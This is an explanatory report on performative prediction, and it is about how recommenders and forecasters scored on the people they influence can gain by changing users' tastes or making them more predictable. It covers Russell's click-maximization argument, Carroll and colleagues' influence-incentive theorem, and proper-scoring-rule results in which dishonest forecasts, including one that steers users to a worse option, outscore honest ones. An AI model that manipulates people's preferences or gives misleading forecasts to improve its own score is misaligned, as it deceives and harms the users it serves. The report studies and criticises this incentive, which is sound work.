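# How performatively optimal policies can gain by making users easier to satisfy

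## What it means to score a policy on the people it has changed

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data they predict. A video platform, for example, trains a model on what viewers have watched and uses it to choose what to show them next. If the model predicts that a viewer will like cooking videos, the platform puts those at the top of the page, and the viewer watches more of them. This is partly because people click on what is in front of them, but the viewer may also come to like cooking videos more after watching them for a few months. Either way, the next batch of viewing data comes from people whom the recommender has already affected.

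The usual way to score a recommender is on data from before it went live. The alternative is to score it on viewers as they are afterwards, and theorists call the model that does best on this second test "performatively optimal". Such a model can score well by showing people better videos. It can also score well because viewers have become easier to satisfy, meaning that the same system can now reach a higher measured reward or a lower loss with them than it could before, whether or not they are better off. People disagree about whether this is a flaw in the criterion or just what happens when a decision-maker counts consequences.

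The underlying problem is older than recommenders. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published forecast would alter the economy and so undermine itself. Traffic apps have the same problem today when drivers crowd onto a route the app reports as clear. Machine learning theory mostly assumed that predictions don't change what they predict, until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) built a framework for cases where they do. One of its motivating examples is that recommendations shape preferences and, through them, consumption.

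### Optimal and stable models

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, and z for one data point, such as a viewer's history together with whether the viewer finished a clip. A loss, written loss(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on z. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ), a function that takes a model and returns the population and behaviour that result from deploying it. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on a distribution D. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the distribution it induces:

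PR(θ) = E over z drawn from D(θ) of loss(z; θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model affects its performative risk both by making the predictions and by shaping the people they are about. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other available model has a lower performative risk. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest risk on the distribution it induces, that is, if θ_S minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ. If a platform's recommender is stable, no other model would do better with the platform's current viewers, but another model might do better with the viewers it would itself produce.

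Perdomo and colleagues show the gap with an example about a biased coin, which works equally well with viewers. There are two equally common kinds of viewer, x = +1 and x = −1, and y is 1 if the viewer finishes a cooking clip. The model predicts that the chance of finishing is 1/2 + θx, and its loss is the squared error. The true chance is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is how far the two kinds differ to begin with and ε is how strongly the model's prediction affects behaviour. The figures below are for the keener kind of viewer (x = +1), with μ and ε both at 0.2.

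| Model | θ | Predicted chance of finishing | Actual chance once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to viewers before any influence | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model is exactly right about how keen its viewers are. The optimal model overstates how keen its own viewers are but still has the lower loss, because its stronger predictions push them further towards one behaviour or the other, which makes them easier to forecast.

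A platform can find the stable model by retraining. It deploys a model, collects fresh data, fits the best model to those data, and repeats. In the example, θ moves from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.248 and approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this works in general if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum amount of curvature everywhere) and if small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the population. Without such conditions, there may be no stable model to find. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall a case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 whenever it is higher. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. They show that a platform can get around this by randomizing. If it picks at random among the successive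 models of any learning algorithm whose average regret vanishes over time, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond.

There is good reason, then, to expect retraining to converge, but the model it converges to can be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem where retraining provably converges to a single stable model, and that model has the *highest* performative risk of any available. The paper compares stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear their own views repeated and take this as confirmation. Its remedy is to optimize the performative risk directly. Optimality, which this report later examines as a possible problem, therefore entered the literature partly as a remedy for bad feedback loops.

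To optimize the performative risk, the learner has to anticipate how people will respond to models it has not yet deployed, which data on current viewers generally do not show. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a model can be tested for stability on its own data, but testing it for optimality requires comparing it with every alternative, each on the population that the alternative would induce. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map first and then optimizing against the estimate. A platform can also rely less on theory and choose models by randomized experiments or A/B tests, which *Performative Power* (2022) contrasts with training on historical data and counts as optimization that takes the model's impact into account. An engineer who ships whichever variant scores better after a live trial is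 selecting partly on how that variant changed its users, to the extent that the change shows up within the trial.

The basic distribution map depends only on the current model, so people respond to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. This simplification matters for anything to do with taste, because real viewers are still affected by what earlier models showed them. Later versions of the theory let the distribution depend on the whole sequence of past models.

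### The same idea for policies and rewards

Many recommenders choose a series of actions, and what they show today affects what a viewer does next week. Reinforcement learning is the standard framework for such problems. A policy π selects an action in each state, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state according to its transition probabilities. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, with later rewards discounted. In the textbook version, the transition probabilities and the reward function are fixed.

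In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own transition probabilities and rewards. One motivating example is a recommender system, which changes who uses the platform and how people interact with it. Let V(π′, M(π)) be the expected discounted reward of policy π′ in the environment that π induces. The *performative value* of π is V(π, M(π)), its expected discounted reward in the environment it induces. A performatively optimal policy has the highest performative value, while a performatively stable policy is the best policy for the environment it induces.

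Their smallest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy plays a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, where ε is a small positive number. Playing a more often therefore lowers its own reward and raises b's. For any θ above zero, b is the better action, so retraining leads to the stable policy of always playing b. Both actions then have a reward of 1/2, so the average reward per step is also 1/2. The optimal policy plays a a quarter of the time and averages 1/2 + ε/8. Playing a occasionally looks like a mistake if the environment is treated as fixed, but it keeps b's reward above 1/2.

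Under stability, a rival policy is evaluated in the environment of the deployed policy and gets no benefit from its own effect, whereas under optimality that benefit counts (Mandal, 2026, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*). Most work on performative reinforcement learning has aimed at stable policies, but *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an algorithm that reaches optimal ones under certain conditions.

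How to model changes in people is partly a matter of convenience. A modeller can include a viewer's taste in the state, in which case even a textbook reinforcement learner with a fixed environment can plan to change it. Or the modeller can leave taste out of the state and treat it as one of the things that make M(π) differ from M(π′). The incentive to change taste can arise either way.

Maximizing a reward is the same as minimizing its negative, so everything said about performative risk has a counterpart for performative value. Perdomo (2025) uses this equivalence in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* when he notes that a loss of −y, where y is the outcome, favours whatever model produces the most y. If y is minutes watched, this loss is an engagement objective.

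### Learning and steering

Suppose that a platform currently runs model φ and considers replacing it with θ. The performative risk of θ then splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

This holds because the same quantity is added and subtracted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) set it out in a survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, and use it to separate two ways of getting a low score. The first term is the new model's loss on people as they are now, and lowering it is *learning*. The bracket is the change in that model's loss when people move from the old distribution to the new one, and making it negative is *steering*.

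The viewers in the table show that learning and steering can have opposite effects. Here φ is the stable model and θ is the optimal one. On the existing viewers, the optimal model does worse, with a loss of 0.194 against 0.188. After the viewers have responded to it, its loss falls by 0.011 to 0.183, so the improvement from steering more than offsets the slightly worse result from learning.

The same holds beyond the example whenever φ is stable. By definition, no model has a lower loss on D(φ) than φ does, so the first term cannot improve on what the platform already has. Any model with lower performative risk than φ, including a performatively optimal one, must therefore get its whole advantage from steering, which is the bracketed term.

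The identity holds for every loss, including ones that reward things most people would welcome, so it does not support reading the bracket as a measure of manipulation. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) discusses early warning systems in American schools, which predict who is likely to drop out so that the school can step in. When the help works, the student graduates and the prediction turns out wrong. The optimal rule may steer students' outcomes under either of two losses. With squared error, it is chosen for accuracy, regardless of whether the outcomes are good. With 1 − y, where y = 1 means graduation, accuracy no longer matters and the optimal rule is whichever one gets the most students through.

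Even with the loss fixed, the size of the steering term does not determine which way a policy steers people. Perdomo gives an example with a yes-or-no outcome in which publishing a forecast of p makes the true probability land within 0.01 of p, always on the side nearer to one half. Forecasts of 0 and 1 then tie for the lowest performative risk, at 0.01, while a forecast of one half has the highest, at about 0.25. If the outcome is graduation, almost no one graduates under the forecast of 0 and almost everyone does under the forecast of 1. Yet starting from a forecast of one half, which produces a true probability of 0.51, the steering terms are nearly equal, at −0.50 for the forecast of 0 and −0.48 for the forecast of 1.

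The bracket compares θ with φ, the model the platform was running before, and years of recommendations may already have shaped the people in D(φ). If φ and θ are the same model, the steering term is zero, however much that model has changed its users. We also can't tell from a distribution of data why people act as they do. A viewer who clicks on cooking videos because they fill the page and a viewer who has come to love cooking can produce the same data, though only the second has undergone a preference shift, a change in what the person wants.

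Both sides accept the identity but disagree about how to interpret the bracketed term. On one view, it is a standing incentive to change people in order to improve the score. The loss falls when users become easier to predict or please, and the criterion has no term for whether they would have wanted to change or whether the service is any better afterwards. A platform that searches hard enough for low performative risk will tend to find models that change users in this way, if they exist, even if nobody intends it. On the other view, steering is ordinary attention to consequences. Schools predict dropout in order to prevent it, and a recommender also shifts its distribution when it introduces someone to a kind of film they come to love. Perdomo calls the influence of predictions on outcomes "a feature, not a bug", and argues that a good predictor has to make use of it. Leaving out the bracketed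 term would mean choosing policies as though they had no effects. If the results are bad, people who hold this view would first question the choice of loss.

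## The case for concern: lower loss from more predictable people

Steering is a concern even when the loss is well chosen. Squared error is a standard way to reward accurate forecasts, and if people ignore a forecast, reporting the true probability minimizes the expected error. But if people respond to the forecast, a forecaster can sometimes score better by reporting something else. The simple coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows where this improvement comes from.

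Take the keener viewers again. The model's forecast is f = 1/2 + θ, and the true chance that they finish a cooking clip is m = 1/2 + μ + εθ. The expected squared error is then

(f − m)² + m(1 − m)

The squared gap between f and m is the forecast error. The other part, m(1 − m), is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, the randomness that remains even when the forecast is exactly right. It is 0.25 when viewers finish half the time, and it falls toward zero as they get closer to always or never finishing. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) use this split in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* to work out how minimizing performative risk affects a population. In ordinary supervised learning the randomness is constant, so a learner can lower its loss only by reducing the forecast error. A learner that minimizes performative risk can also lower its loss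 by making people less random.

Putting in the coin's formulas for f and m and simplifying gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This has its minimum at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), while the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). With μ and ε still at 0.2, these values are 1/3 and 1/4. The less keen viewers are a mirror image and contribute the same loss.

| Forecast | Actual chance once deployed | Forecast error | Randomness | Performative risk |
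|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (fitted before any influence) | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

Compared with the stable model, the optimal one loses 0.0069 on learning and gains 0.0111 from steering. Of that gain, 0.0086 comes from viewers becoming less random and 0.0025 from their moving closer to the forecast. A platform with perfect knowledge of its viewers would therefore still choose to forecast 83.3% when the true chance is 76.7%, so more data would not fix the gap. The viewers are also easier to satisfy, since even a perfectly accurate forecaster would now have a lower loss than before.

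The gain is modest. Performative risk falls by about 2%, and the keener viewers finish 1.7 percentage points more of their clips. The last row shows why the optimal forecast is below 100%. A forecast of 100% would make viewers more predictable still, but the forecast error would add more to the loss than the extra predictability would remove.

Retraining misses this gain because each round treats the viewers as fixed. Algorithms that search for the optimum also estimate how changing the forecast would shift the viewers, and they use that estimate. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, describe the goal as a model that "both induces a favorable data distribution and performs well" on it. A "favorable" distribution here is one that allows a lower loss. The gradient they use has one term for the fit to a given population and another for how the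 population would move.

### How far the optimal forecast goes

Tsoy and colleagues study yes-or-no outcomes whose probability changes linearly with the forecast. One way to write such a response is

m = (1 − α)s + αf

where α is how strongly people follow the forecast and s is the one forecast that would come true. The keener viewers have s = 75% and α = 0.2, while the less keen have s = 25%. If a forecaster cares about a single period and α is below 1/2, the best forecast satisfies

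f − 1/2 = (1 − α)(s − 1/2) / (1 − 2α)

unless this would put it below 0 or above 100%, in which case the best forecast is the nearer of those two. When people follow forecasts (α above zero), the best forecast is on the same side of 50% as s but further out. Within the allowed range, it overshoots the truth by α times its own distance from 50%. For the keener viewers this is a fifth of 33.3 points, or 6.7 points, as in the table.

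Once α reaches 1/2, the best forecast is 0 or 100%, even if s differs only slightly from 50%. More lopsided groups reach this point at a lower α. With s at 75%, the best forecast is already 100% when α is 1/3. If the group is evenly split, with s at 50%, and α is 0.6, an honest forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 100% both have a loss of 0.20. The forecaster therefore gains equally by pushing people hard in either direction.

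Optimal forecasts sometimes influence people less than other forecasts do. Tsoy and colleagues compare the optimal forecaster with a naive one that ignores the effect of its own forecasts, and find that the naive one shifts the one-period mean more when people react against forecasts. The coin example shows why if ε is −0.2 instead of 0.2. Suppose the coin represents a road that jams on 70% of evenings when nobody publishes a forecast. The naive forecast is 70%, which keeps some drivers away and lowers the chance of a jam to 66%. The optimal forecast is 64.3%, which keeps fewer drivers away and lowers the chance only to 67.1%. It understates the risk of a jam because doing so keeps traffic more predictable. The incentive is to reduce randomness whether ε is positive or negative, which means influencing people more when they follow forecasts and less when they resist them.

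### Repeated forecasts

Tsoy and colleagues extend their analysis to repeated forecasts, like those a platform makes every day. They conclude that minimizing performative risk can have larger side effects than methods that do not model the shift. The size of these effects depends heavily on whether people drift back to their old habits. If something keeps pulling the keener viewers towards s = 75%, a constant forecast of 83.3% moves them to 76.7% and no further. If s is instead whatever viewers did in the previous round, small shifts add up.

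The table below follows the keener viewers in this second case, with α still at 0.2.

| Policy | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 2 | Loss in round 10 | Share finishing in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the current rate | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 75% |
| Best forecast for each round on its own | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.055 | 95% |
| Always forecast 100% | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.027 | 97% |

An honest forecaster leaves the viewers unchanged. A forecaster that optimizes one round at a time is not optimizing for long-term changes in viewers, yet its forecasts rise each round and reach 100% in the eighth. A forecaster that looks ahead can do worse in the first round, as in the last row, to make viewers almost perfectly predictable later. Its later forecasts are also nearly correct, so a check of recent accuracy would reveal little wrong.

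Izzo and colleagues score a model by its loss on the population after the population has settled. In this example, constant forecasts of 100% and 0% score equally well, because viewers end up always finishing under the first and never finishing under the second, so neither forecast has any loss. An optimizer can exploit this effect without waiting for people to settle. The algorithm of Izzo and colleagues estimates from recent deployments how the population responds and calculates where it would end up.

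Whether real viewers are more like the first case or the second depends on how durable their habits are, which we have to learn from data rather than from the mathematics.

### Other ways of scoring forecasts

The same incentive exists well beyond squared error. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting the true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score, whose negative is the loss used to train large language models. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that the expected loss under any proper rule splits in the same way, into the forecast's distance from the outcome's distribution and the outcome's own uncertainty. They describe a forecaster who "manipulates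 towards easier problems". In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan likewise found, in theory and in numerical tests, that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked how common such cases are. They were motivated partly by the idea that an AI system might be safer if it only made forecasts and pursued no goals of its own. They call a forecast honest if it matches the probabilities that hold once the forecast is out. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct situations in which exactly one honest forecast exists and a dishonest one still scores higher, even though any change in the forecast shifts the actual probabilities by a smaller amount. They also prove that if people's response is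 a smooth random function of a fairly general kind, the highest-scoring forecast is almost surely dishonest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues then simulated how large the distortion might be. They drew 1,000 random linear responses to a forecast over five outcomes and found the best forecast under squared error for 948 of them. They stopped the rest because they ran too long. The distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10, with half the cases between 0.04 and 0.14. Stronger influence went with larger distortions, but only loosely (a correlation of 0.31), and the location of the honest forecast mattered more.

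These results show that the incentive exists and does not depend on one particular loss, but they are much weaker evidence of its size among real people. The amount of influence in the coin example was an assumption, and the simulated responses came from a random number generator, so an average distortion of 0.10 does not indicate how far a recommender would misjudge or move its users. The theorems also describe the best possible forecast, which an actual system may fail to find. Changing the scoring rule can shrink or remove the incentive, but the usual rules leave it in place.

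The distortion can also be invisible in the data. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a user takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster leads the user to the better action and has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest possible for an honest forecast of a yes-or-no outcome. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better action and 25% for the worse one, the user takes the worse one. The error falls to 0.19, and the user's chance of success halves. The forecast for the chosen action is correct, and no outcome contradicts the false forecast because nobody took the other action. In their road version, a forecaster who finds one highway hard to predict announces a terrible jam there, and drivers switch to a highway that is easier to predict.

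This is a stronger example than the coin because the forecaster does better by sending the user to a worse option. It assumes that the user follows the forecasts without question and has no other source of information. People who have tried both actions before might notice a problem.

### Whether people are worse off

The harm is plain in the two-action example because the user wanted to succeed. But the coin records only whether viewers finish clips. Calling the rise from 75% to 76.7% harmful requires a view about what is good for the viewers, which squared error does not include.

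Tsoy and colleagues discuss drugs and traffic as cases where a shift can be good or bad. The arithmetic of the coin illustrates both outcomes for a drug, if patients do better when they expect it to work. For a drug that would help 75% of patients under an honest forecast, the optimal forecast is 83.3%, which raises the share helped to 76.7%. Patients may well be glad of that, although the forecast misleads them about their odds. For a drug that would help 25% under an honest forecast, the optimal forecast is 16.7%, which lowers the share to 23.3%. The score improves by the same amount in both cases. On the jammed road, drivers might prefer the naive forecast because it prevents slightly more jams than the optimal one, unless the traffic it turns away just jams another road.

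Requiring honest forecasts would not solve the problem. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would become accurate once published. The expected squared error is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for each of the other two. Choosing the honest forecast with the lowest loss therefore rules out 60%, but it does not favor a bank that will probably survive over one that will probably fail.

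A forecaster who avoids steering can also serve people badly. Perdomo proved that forecasts can be stable and pass every calibration test, meaning that they match average outcomes within every group checked, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the outcome is a patient's recovery, there seems little reason to prefer a calibrated forecast of 50% to one that makes recovery nearly certain. As with the graduation forecasts, though, a forecast that made recovery nearly impossible would score just as well.

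In a realistic medical example, a model becomes more accurate while patients do worse, although no one is optimizing performative risk. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups and makes the model better at telling them apart.

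The same rise in accuracy can accompany an improvement. Suppose a hospital has been giving everyone a drug to prevent heart attacks, but the drug does low-risk patients more harm than good. If the hospital uses a model to restrict the drug to high-risk patients, low-risk patients have fewer heart attacks than before. The gap in heart attack rates between the two groups widens, and again the model separates them better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that to tell the two cases apart, a hospital has to know which outcome is desirable and how it treated patients before it adopted the model.

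## The case for concern: higher reward from users who are easier to please

Under squared error, a viewer who never finishes cooking clips is as good as one who always does, because both are easy to predict. But most recommenders maximize something like clicks or watch time, and a viewer who reliably ignores everything produces no reward. The direction in which users change therefore matters, since with this kind of reward they become easier to satisfy when the platform can get more clicks or minutes out of them.

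### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Social media platforms typically choose content with algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what is on the screen.
2. This probability depends on the user as well as the item, and what users see affects what they want later.
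3. The more predictable a user is, the more reliably the platform can find items that the user will click on, and the more it earns.
4. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
5. An algorithm that learns to maximize clicks will therefore learn to change users' minds, and will tend to push them towards the extremes.

Russell argues that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," not just to show people what they already like.

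The first three steps describe an incentive and are hard to dispute. The fourth is a claim about people that needs data, although Russell remarks that it is hard to imagine which articles a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. The fifth needs the most support, because the algorithm has to detect slow effects of today's content on next month's clicks, and the content has to change people enough for those effects to stand out from the noise. A platform might also promote extreme videos just because people click on them today. Users might then become more extreme as a by-product, even though that change isn't what raised the score.

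Russell also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but the five steps alone cannot establish that. He was more guarded in an interview for the World Economic Forum, *What is AI?* (2022), where he said that algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that the companies hold the data that could settle the question. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) found that, on YouTube after 2019, recommendations on average made partisan viewing more moderate than users' own choices would have. That counts against the predicted outcome on one platform, but the incentive could still exist.

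Russell's diagnosis also changed between the book and the interview. In the book, he treats the trouble with social media as an instance of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. Clicks were the wrong objective. In the interview, he says the same failure threatens any system that tries to satisfy human preferences, because it can do so by changing them until they are already satisfied. If so, a better measure of what people want would not be enough to fix the problem. He doesn't conclude that platforms should leave preferences alone, since even reading a newspaper changes them, and he admits that we have no good way of saying which changes are good.

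*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) presents the argument as a causal diagram. Clicks depend on users' opinions, which depend on the posts they saw earlier, so a system that maximizes clicks over some period has an incentive to control those opinions. The argument isn't limited to political extremity. The paper suggests that more emotional users may also be easier to predict.

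### A recommender with two tastes

The following example and its numbers are invented to show how the incentive works. A platform can serve two kinds of clip, A and B, and its users prefer one or the other. The table gives the reward per step, which we can think of as the share of clips users finish in a month.

| | Platform serves A | Platform serves B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with taste A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
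| Users with taste B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The platform has two policies, always A and always B, and users eventually acquire a taste for whatever it serves. With taste-A users, the reward is 0.6 for serving A and 0.1 for serving B. With taste-B users, it is 0.9 for B and 0.2 for A. Both policies are stable because each gets a higher reward than the other from the users it produces. Always serving B is performatively optimal, with a performative value of 0.9 compared with 0.6 for always serving A. If the platform now serves A, switching to B loses 0.5 on its current users (learning) and gains 0.8 once their taste has changed (steering).

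Under either policy, people end up getting exactly the kind of clip they like, and B earns more only because people with taste B finish more of what they like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes might be easier to satisfy. More content may be available for them, or people may hold them more strongly and so engage more than someone with neutral tastes. In their model, an item's value to a user is the inner product of the user's preference vector and the item's vector, so a user with the same preferences held twice as strongly yields twice the engagement from the same items. They also point out that a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still perform well by the usual engagement metrics, as long as that person stayed engaged.

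So far, the platform has lost no reward while changing users' taste. Suppose now that it has to change their taste gradually, by serving 40% A and 60% B for two steps. Users still have taste A during these steps, so the platform earns 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3 per step. After that they have taste B, and the platform earns 0.9 per step. Its total over H steps is 0.9H − 1.2, compared with 0.6H if it keeps serving A.

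| Steps | Keep serving A | Change users to taste B | The same change, judged by taste A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.8 | 3.4 |

Changing the users earns the platform more total reward if it looks more than four steps ahead. If it discounts later rewards instead of stopping at a fixed date, the change is worthwhile when each step counts for more than about 71% of the one before. In a three-step A/B test, the total reward would be 1.5 with the change and 1.8 without it, so the platform would reject the change. In a five-step test, the totals would be 3.3 and 3.0, so it would approve it. A platform that only retrained on its current users would never try the change, because B earns 0.1 in their data.

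The platform records an improvement from 6.0 to 7.8 over ten steps, but the last column is cause for concern because it shows that, by users' initial standards, their feed has fallen from 6.0 to 1.4. Users would not complain at the end, because by then they like B. The incentive to change users' tastes also depends on what those tastes are at the start. If users had started with taste B, the optimal policy would have left their tastes unchanged.

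### How general the incentive is

The two-taste platform is a special case of a theorem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The paper extends the usual reinforcement learning framework so that the system's actions can change the person's reward function, which is how that person evaluates what the system does. The theorem concerns "real-time" reward, which scores each step by the person's reward function at that step. Clicks work like this because people click according to their preferences at the time.

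Their Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each action has a certain outcome.
- The person has one of two reward functions and starts with the original one.
- A particular action, in a state that the system can reach, switches the person to the other reward function, and nothing can switch them back.

Suppose that, after the switch, some policy earns a long-run average reward that is higher, by a positive margin, than any policy can earn without switching. Then over a long enough horizon there is an influence incentive, because every optimal policy makes the switch and so changes what the person wants compared with doing nothing.

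The proof constructs a policy that makes the switch as quickly as possible and then follows the better policy. Getting to the switch takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along the way is fixed, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing with time. The constructed policy therefore eventually earns more total reward than any policy that never switches. Because the setting is finite and deterministic, only finitely many such policies need checking, and one horizon is long enough to beat them all.

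In the two-taste example, the margin is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 per step. Each of the two transition steps earns 0.6 less than the steps that follow, for a one-time loss of 1.2. Dividing 1.2 by 0.3 gives the four steps found above. The theorem does not specify how long the horizon must be. If the change loses a lot of reward and the margin is small, the required horizon could be longer than any platform plans for.

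Real changes of taste are rarely permanent, but the incentive can remain even when they are temporary. If taste B wears off after some number of steps and the platform has to repeat the two-step transition, repeating the cycle still earns more reward than serving A as long as taste B lasts for more than two steps each time. The assumption that the higher reward lasts matters more. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system gets a reward of 1 per step if it leaves a person alone. If it changes the person, it gets −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Changing the person yields more total reward over any horizon from 6 to 15 steps, but not over 16 or more. The theorem excludes such cases by comparing long-run averages.

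The theorem does not show that the influence is bad. In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates the first step at −100, but his new self rates each later step at +100, so changing him yields a net gain over a horizon of three or more steps. The researchers note that the influence can look welcome in a different story with the same mathematical structure, such as one in which an AI trainer nudges a tired person into feeling energetic. They also compare eight candidate objectives for handling all such cases and find flaws in every one.

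In another example, the influence is harder to defend because neither version of the person wants it. At each step, the system can either do nothing or influence the person. The original self gives a reward of 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influence, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing, which also returns an influenced person to their original self. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 in real-time reward, while influencing the person in every step but the last earns 185, because the influenced self gives higher rewards for everything. Counting the higher total as a benefit, on the grounds that someone who gives higher rewards is happier, assumes that we can compare rewards given by two different selves. An engagement metric has this assumption built in, because it counts every click equally, whatever state the person is in.

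### Less random choices

When users' choices become less random, engagement can rise along with forecasting scores, even if people like each clip no more than before. In another invented example, a viewer wants cooking on half of all visits and travel on the other half, and finishes 80% of clips that suit the mood and 20% of those that don't. If the platform can't tell the mood in advance, the viewer finishes 50% of clips on average, whatever it shows. If its recommendations lead the viewer to want cooking on 90% of visits, the platform can always show cooking, and the viewer finishes 74%.

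A platform that could detect the viewer's mood would get 80% before and after the change, so better information would remove this incentive. Better information would not help in the two-taste example, where the platform already knows what its users like and can get at most 0.6 from taste A. Russell's argument combines the two effects. Extreme users are worth more to the platform because it can predict what they will click on, but they become predictable because what they want changes.

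Data on users' choices may not show which effect is at work. Ashton and Franklin (2022) add, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, that a recommender that keeps retraining may score better simply because it has learned about its users. Some users may also welcome a change in their preferences, like someone who has always wanted to enjoy mushrooms and finally does.

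### When hard-to-serve users leave

The average loss can fall even if no user changes. Suppose a platform has 80 users with a loss of 0.1 and 20 with a loss of 0.5. The average loss is 0.18. If the 20 dissatisfied users leave, it falls to 0.10, although the platform serves the remaining 80 no better than before.

Performative optimality can favour this outcome over a better alternative. Suppose the platform could instead use a model that gives all 100 users a loss of 0.16, which is low enough for everyone to stay. On the current population, this model has a lower average loss than the one that serves 20 users poorly (0.16 versus 0.18). But once those 20 users leave, the other model's average loss falls to 0.10, while the alternative's stays at 0.16. A platform that minimizes performative risk would therefore choose the model that drives away a fifth of its users.

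This depends on scoring a model by its average over users. If each user counts as 1 minus their loss, the fairer model's 100 users total 84, and the 80 who stay with the other model total 72. A platform that maximizes total watch time therefore has a reason to keep people who are hard to serve, at least while they bring in more than they cost. The danger is greater for teams that judge a model by average accuracy or satisfaction among active users.

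*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) described this feedback before the theory of performative prediction existed. It models a service whose users belong to several groups. In each round, new users join every group and some existing users leave, with more leaving from groups with higher loss. The service then retrains to minimize average loss on its current users. A group that shrinks has less weight in the next model's training, so the model serves it worse and more of its members leave.

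In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began at the same size with similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations then left one slightly smaller, and after 500 rounds it had almost disappeared from the data. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an equal balance is unstable if helping one group hurts the others enough, relative to how readily people leave when their loss rises.

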